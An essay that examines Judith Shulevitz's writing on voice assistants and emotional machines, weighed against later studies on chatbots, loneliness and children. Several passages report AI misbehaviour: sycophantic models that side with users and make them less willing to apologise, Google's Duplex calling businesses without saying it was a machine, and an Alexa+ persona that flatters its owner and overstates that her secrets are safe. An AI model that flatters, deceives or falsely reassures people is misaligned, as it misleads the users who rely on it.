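Shulevitz expected lifelike machines to draw people in. The article covers affective computing, the engineering of machines that detect, and later simulate, human emotion. Rosalind Picard of MIT had founded the field about 20 years earlier. She told Shulevitz that engineers at the time associated emotion with irrationality. Picard said most AI research dealt with the nouns and verbs of what people do, while she was interested in the adverbs. A person can pick up a phone angrily or lovingly, and the difference matters to anyone watching.

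Affectiva, a company Picard had co-founded in 2009, was teaching computers to detect such differences. Its researchers began with recordings of natural speech, many from online videos. Workers in Cairo labeled the emotion in each recording, along with the grunts, giggles and pauses, and three to five workers had to agree on each label. An hour of speech could take 20 hours to label. Once the computer had enough examples of angry or sad voices, it could label new recordings itself, so the collection grew much faster. Ellipsis Health had a more specialized aim, to find signs of depression in patients' speech during a doctor's visit. Shulevitz had hoped that sarcasm would be too difficult for machines, but Björn Schuller, a professor at Imperial College London, told her that he had taught them to recognize it by comparing a speaker's words with the tone.

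The next step would be for devices to generate emotion as well as detect it. Taniya Mishra, who led Affectiva's work on voices, imagined a car that would listen to her complain after work, notice that she always felt bad on a certain day of the week and play a song that had cheered her up before. Shulevitz writes that at that point such devices will no longer be assistants but "will have become companions."

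Shulevitz acknowledges that no smart speaker could do this in 2018. She was less careful on the radio, saying in BackStory's *Alexa, I'm lonely* that computers can detect feelings as well as people can and sometimes better. The method she describes in the article does not support that claim. Even when workers agree that a voice sounds sad, the speaker may be tired or acting, and a computer trained on the workers' labels learns to predict listeners' opinions. Later in the article, she says that labeling emotions can't capture their full complexity.

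### What she feared

Some of her fears were already familiar to the public, such as hackers and companies selling private information. She had begun unplugging her speakers when she did not expect to use them for a while. Google had also alarmed many people that May by demonstrating Duplex, a program that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant and said "um" during the calls, without telling the receptionists it was a machine. Google said afterward that Duplex would always identify itself, but Shulevitz pointed out that other developers might not be as honorable.

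She was more interested in the harm a device could do when it worked exactly as its makers intended. They wanted it to be frictionless, with no steps between wanting something and getting it, and she thought people would lose the moment in which they reflect on whether they want it. She also feared that the noise of a house full of sociable machines would take away the silence in which people think and do creative work.

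She also worried about flattery. A good friend sometimes says unwelcome things, and she asked how anyone could program a machine to know when a person needs to hear them. A company that wants its assistant to be pleasant has good reason to make it change the subject when a conversation becomes emotional, or ignore rudeness. In 2014 she had mocked a columnist for worrying about children who insulted Siri, but in 2018 she listed an assistant's failure to object to bad manners among the ways it could spoil children. She seems to have come around to his view, though she did not mention the earlier essay.

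Besides worrying about children's manners, Shulevitz fears that those who grow up talking to machines that imitate feelings from a limited stock of approved responses may learn to understand their own feelings in those terms. She calls the result "mass-produced interiority" and compares these children to Echo, the nymph in Greek myth who could only repeat what others said. This is the article's most original idea, but also its least supported. Shulevitz draws on Madeleine L'Engle's novel *A Wrinkle in Time*, in which a disembodied voice controls what people say, and on her own teenagers, who clutched their phones to avoid a moment's boredom. She cites no study of children who had lived with a voice assistant, though a long-term one was hardly possible when Amazon's Echo was only four years old. Children also pick up ready-made language for their feelings from songs and television, and she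 does not explain why a talking speaker would do more damage.

On *BackStory* she put the danger more simply. She conceded that an assistant that imitates friendship well "can kind of do the job" of keeping someone company, but said it would be there to sell things, or might be working for a government. She thought the disadvantages outweighed the convenience. This answers the difficulty left by her article on loneliness, because a cat can comfort its owner without trying to sell her anything. It is also a stronger objection than her 2014 complaint that companies were collecting data on children, because a company that has a lonely customer's trust can use it to change what the customer does.

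Toward the end of the cover story she writes, "Maybe I'm wrong," and considers that assistants might develop richer inner lives than their owners. This happens in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system and learns from it how to love other people. She finds it hard to imagine any real software developing such an inner life, but admits that her imagination may be at fault. She does not consider that she could also be wrong because people might go on using smart speakers mostly for music and kitchen timers.

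Her last argument comes from her years in therapy. She says that people prefer to avoid painful feelings, and that a companion without feelings makes this easy. The University of Scranton required its incoming class of 2023 to read the article for a writing exam, and asked the students how far they shared her concerns.

### Klara

For her third piece, she returned to her usual work and reviewed a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro. It takes place in a future America where parents buy robots called Artificial Friends, or AFs, to keep their children company. The narrator, Klara, is a solar-powered AF. A sick girl named Josie picks her out in a shop, and Klara comes to believe that the Sun can heal Josie.

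Shulevitz (2021) begins *The Radiant Inner Life of a Robot*, her review for *The Atlantic*, with Klara in the shop window. Shulevitz admires how much Klara notices and how well she interprets it. Klara sees a boy AF trailing a few steps behind his child and wonders what it would be like "to know that your child didn't want you". When she believes a beggar and his dog have died in a doorway, she is sad but glad they were together.

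In the 2018 cover story, the machine imitated feeling and might leave its owner shallower, whereas in the novel the machine has an inner life, and the boy AF suffers from being unwanted. This change of emphasis doesn't show that Shulevitz had changed her mind about Alexa. A novelist can give a robot any feelings he likes, and she had long insisted that readers should not hold fiction to the standards they apply to public statements. But the novel does explore the possibility that she had raised with "Maybe I'm wrong" and then found hard to imagine.

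Servants appear in all three pieces. In 2014 Shulevitz worried about children who would grow up giving orders to robots, and in 2018 she compared Alexa to the ideal servant in a Victorian manor. *The Atlantic* introduced her 2021 review as Ishiguro's return to "masters and servants", with a love story between a machine and the girl who owns it. The children in Kahn's laboratory had similarly said that Robovie could be their friend and that a person could own it.

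Unlike the first two pieces, the review is also about religion. Anders, in *Kazuo Ishiguro's Daytime Horror*, quotes Shulevitz's description of Klara, the machine who prays in Ishiguro's novel, as an "improbable priestess of something very like an ancient nature cult". Shulevitz thought Ishiguro was attempting "reenchantment" in *Klara and the Sun*, or the return of magic to a world that had lost it, and that old gods and monsters showed through his realistic surface. In *The Atlantic* three years earlier, she had compared Alexa's voice to God's, because a voice that comes from nowhere in particular has unusual power over the listener.

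## Where she and the makers of voice assistants disagree

Most of the engineers Shulevitz interviewed for her 2018 cover story were optimistic about what they were building. She quotes them at length, and several make a good case for their optimism.

### What the designers offered

Toni Reid was the Amazon vice president in charge of the Alexa Experience. When Amazon asked her to join the Echo team in 2014, she scoffed at working on a speaker. Then she put one in her kitchen. Her daughters, aged 10 and 7, started chatting to it at once, and the family had music in the house again after years without any. Reid told Shulevitz that an Echo's basic appeal is that it frees people's hands. It can make out speech from a distance, so someone can cook while asking for a song or ordering toilet paper. Shulevitz believed her, because she herself had stopped hunting for songs and now asked Alexa for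 Leonard Cohen when she felt gloomy.

Parents also bought smart speakers to cut screen time at home. In a 2018 report by NPR and Edison Research, close to half of the parents who had recently bought one gave this reason. Shulevitz's stepson and his wife bought an Echo because their two-year-old thought any computer screen meant television. Catrin Morris, a mother of two in Washington, D.C., had struggled to keep her rule against devices at dinner. With Alexa, the family could settle an argument about forks and spoons without anyone reaching for a phone. But Morris announced every week that she was going to throw Alexa in the trash, because her daughters barked insults at it.

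Shulevitz's article leaves out people with disabilities, for whom the case for voice assistants is stronger. Amazon describes customers with mobility impairments who run an entire household by voice. A blind person can hold an object up to an Echo Show, which has a camera, and hear what it is. Amazon naturally picks its best examples, but these customers gain much more than convenience.

Taniya Mishra of Affectiva wanted a car that would listen without tiring, zoning out or breaking off to make dinner. Reid had similar hopes. McGirt (2018), in *Amazon's Echo Device Chief on the Risk of Alexa's Many Rewards*, reports that Reid's vision for the smart speaker included an assistant that would know to cheer people up when they felt sad.

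### Speaking like a person

Google had hired Emma Coats from the film studio Pixar to work on its Assistant's personality. Her main rule was that the Assistant could talk like a person but "should never pretend to be one." If a user asked about its favorite ice cream, it might recommend Neapolitan because there is something in it for everyone, but it would not claim to have eaten any. Alexa's writers followed much the same rule. Amazon said that a million people proposed marriage to Alexa in 2017. When Shulevitz proposed, Alexa declined, saying that she was on Earth and it was "in the cloud."

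Coats's colleague James Giangola was responsible for making the Assistant sound normal, and his methods were somewhat at odds with the rule. He gave the actress who recorded the voice a backstory in which she was a physics professor's youngest daughter from Colorado, had won a children's quiz show and liked kayaking. Users never heard the story, but Google had chosen a voice to suggest someone like her. Duplex, the program that telephoned businesses without saying it was a machine, broke the rule outright. Shulevitz pointed out that the receptionists it called, unlike people who buy a smart speaker, had not agreed to talk to a machine.

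Sherry Turkle, whose earlier work Shulevitz drew on, now rejects even the careful version. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses Turkle's new book of the same name and quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." By this standard, the Assistant is pretending to be a person when it says it wishes it had arms. Developers reply that people will treat machines as human anyway. Turkle answers that someone who names a car is projecting a personality onto it, whereas a chatbot behaves in ways that make people feel heard and even loved.

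Shulevitz's argument shows that Coats's rule covers less than it seems to, because a program can make no false statements about itself and still lead people to respond as if someone were there. But "deception" is too strong a word for what happens to many users. Shulevitz was not deceived when she told her Assistant that she was lonely.

The website Hmm Daily had gone further than Turkle in October 2018, when it responded to the cover story by calling the packaging of the "ahuman as human" inherently evil and recommending that people take a hammer to their smart speakers. It praised Shulevitz's reporting and her openness about her own susceptibility, but complained that she only worried. It argued that an industry that had produced Facebook did not care whom it harmed, and that rueful essays let educated readers feel uneasy while they went on ordering paper towels by voice. This is a fair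 criticism of how the article ends, since she proposes no law or boycott and her own remedy is to unplug her speakers now and then. But destroying the speakers is poor advice for people who need voice commands to turn on the lights.

### The pause before buying

To Reid, "frictionless" meant convenient, but the word made Shulevitz think of "a capitalist prison" where people are captives of their own whims. She quotes Adam Greenfield, a writer on cities and technology, who argues in *Radical Technologies* that such design is meant to "short-circuit the process of reflection" between noticing a desire and paying to satisfy it.

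Reid's career lends Greenfield some support. Before the Echo, she worked on the Dash Wand, a scanner and microphone for adding items to an Amazon shopping cart, which was plainly meant to make buying easier. But how much the lost pause matters depends on what follows it. Shulevitz lost nothing by getting to Leonard Cohen sooner, while someone who orders a kitchen appliance on impulse has spent money and may have to return it.

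A remark in her article by Rohit Prasad, the head scientist on Alexa's artificial-intelligence team, supports her case more than Greenfield's theory does. He told her that Alexa was an "action engine". A search engine returns a list of results, but Alexa picks one. A shopper who takes the first thing offered therefore skips comparing products as well as the moment of doubt. Shulevitz cites this as a reason users need to trust Alexa but does not connect it with friction.

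Amazon has kept removing steps. Pero (2026), in *The AI Voice Assistant Arms Race Is Far From Over*, notes that Alexa+, the newer version, can already order food. According to documents seen by Business Insider, Amazon is also working on a project that would let people book a ride and text a friend in one request. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that the company has since added instant voice checkout for bookings. So the design has gone the way Shulevitz expected, but she offers no figures on whether it makes people buy things they later regret. Amazon could investigate this by comparing how often customers return voice orders and screen orders.

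### Company for lonely people

Researchers have since tested whether talking to a machine relieves loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to Shulevitz's concerns, because it included voices. Four of its authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third of the conditions used text, a third used a neutral voice and a third used a more expressive one. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

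By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. That doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely, because they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have wanted to talk more.

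The comparison between typing and speaking is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. After adjusting for time spent, people who spoke to either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, although these advantages faded with heavy use. Those who typed also revealed more about themselves, whereas Shulevitz thought the voice drew confessions out of people. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private and lets people imagine whatever voice suits them. Shulevitz made a similar point in 2014 about voices without bodies, and text leaves even more to the imagination. People did spend longer with the expressive voice, about six minutes a day compared with a little over four for text, but listening to an answer also takes longer than reading one.

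Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, supplied the comparisons that Fang's trial lacked. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester of university either texted an unfamiliar first-year student, texted Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial with a similar result, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

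Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the university's account of the study, Li suggests that students chatting with Sam lacked the chance to give something back. That would also explain the finding about pets in Shulevitz's article on loneliness, since pets need care. The researchers add that their study does not show that chatbots are harmful, and that one might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly, than for students who can meet others on campus.

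None of this shows that chatbots displace people, but Shi, Fang and colleagues found an early sign of it in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather tell a person or a chatbot about an emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred the chatbot. Yet talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, also of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

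Turkle offers an explanation in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, an interview with Hayes (2026). She thinks people who talk to chatbots begin to hold one another to the same standard. But Shi's participants reported a preference, and someone can prefer to confide certain things to a chatbot and still see their friends as often.

### Flattery

Shulevitz asked in 2018 how anyone could program a machine to offer tough love. The evidence since then supports her worry about flattery more strongly than any of her other fears. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where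 people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The same team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, over eight turns. Some used a flattering chatbot, and the rest used one that the researchers had modified not to flatter. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

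The second chatbot shows that engineers can build a machine that disagrees with people, which partly answers Shulevitz's question. The difficulty is selling it, because customers prefer the chatbot that doesn't disagree with them.

Two further experiments by Cheng and colleagues bear on Coats's rule. Participants read a reply to an imagined quarrel, and the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Flattery worked equally well in both cases, and it made no difference whether the reply was warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like. A program can therefore be honest about being software and still talk someone out of an apology. Turkle's remedy might not help much either, if a machine-like style leaves the effect intact. These experiments used written replies, though, and spoken ones could work differently.

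### Alexa+ as a confidant

Shulevitz expected voice assistants to become skilled conversationalists "within our lifetimes", and they did in about seven years. She also expected them to imitate emotion, and the expressive voice in Fang's trial did this well enough that software rated it happier than the neutral one. Her fear that children would learn their feelings from canned responses is more outdated, because a language model composes a new answer each time.

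The New Yorker's *When A.I. is a member of the family* (2026) describes a mother named Roschelle who bought her first Alexa to remind her of school forms and doctors' appointments. She eventually had nine around the house. In the late summer of 2025 they became chattier, complimenting her taste in music and her dedication to healthy eating. Amazon had installed Alexa+ on millions of devices without asking their owners' consent, though the company said it had notified Prime subscribers and explained how to opt out. Roschelle called hers Sapphire and described her dreams to it. It told her it remembered how hard December was for her.

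Sapphire is very close to the companion Shulevitz predicted, down to the flattery, whereas Amazon's *The Alexa Personality*, a guide for developers, specifies that Alexa is not "chummy" or "fawning". Sapphire also assured Roschelle that her secrets were safe. Amazon told the magazine that people review an "extremely small fraction" of voice recordings and that it does not sell customers' personal data. If that is true, Shulevitz's gibe about assistants "selling our secrets" was wrong about the selling, but Sapphire's assurance was still too strong, because a stranger may hear the recordings. Roschelle kept talking to the people in her life, and one household can't show how common her attachment is.

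### What nobody has measured in children

Shulevitz worried most about children, the group on which the trials above provide the least evidence. Participants averaged 40 years old in Fang's trial and 38 in Cheng's, and Li's were university students. Even with children, a four-week trial could not test her idea that those who grow up with talking machines will find it harder to name and understand their own feelings. Researchers would have to follow children for years, in homes with and without such devices, and record how they describe what they feel.

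Use of the technology has far outpaced such research. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, mostly for research and schoolwork. Companies are also putting the technology into dolls and robots. In Rosalsky's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a child-development expert sees real promise in such toys but fears that they may displace the relationships children need most. Axios also mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's first device will be a screenless smart speaker, meant as a humanlike companion for the home. Parents who bought an Echo to get their children away from screens may find it attractive for the same reason.

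Turkle's evidence about children comes mostly from talking to them and their teachers. She describes an eight-year-old in Chicago who calls his grandparents in China and talks to ChatGPT on the same phone, and who regards them all as personalities he can reach by phone. His story can't show how the habit will affect him. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, is more cautious. She told Axios that adolescence is a sensitive time for learning to deal with other people, and that AI can remove some of the friction from which teenagers learn. She also said that broad claims are hard to make, because a device the whole family uses in the kitchen is different from a chatbot a child talks to alone in a bedroom.
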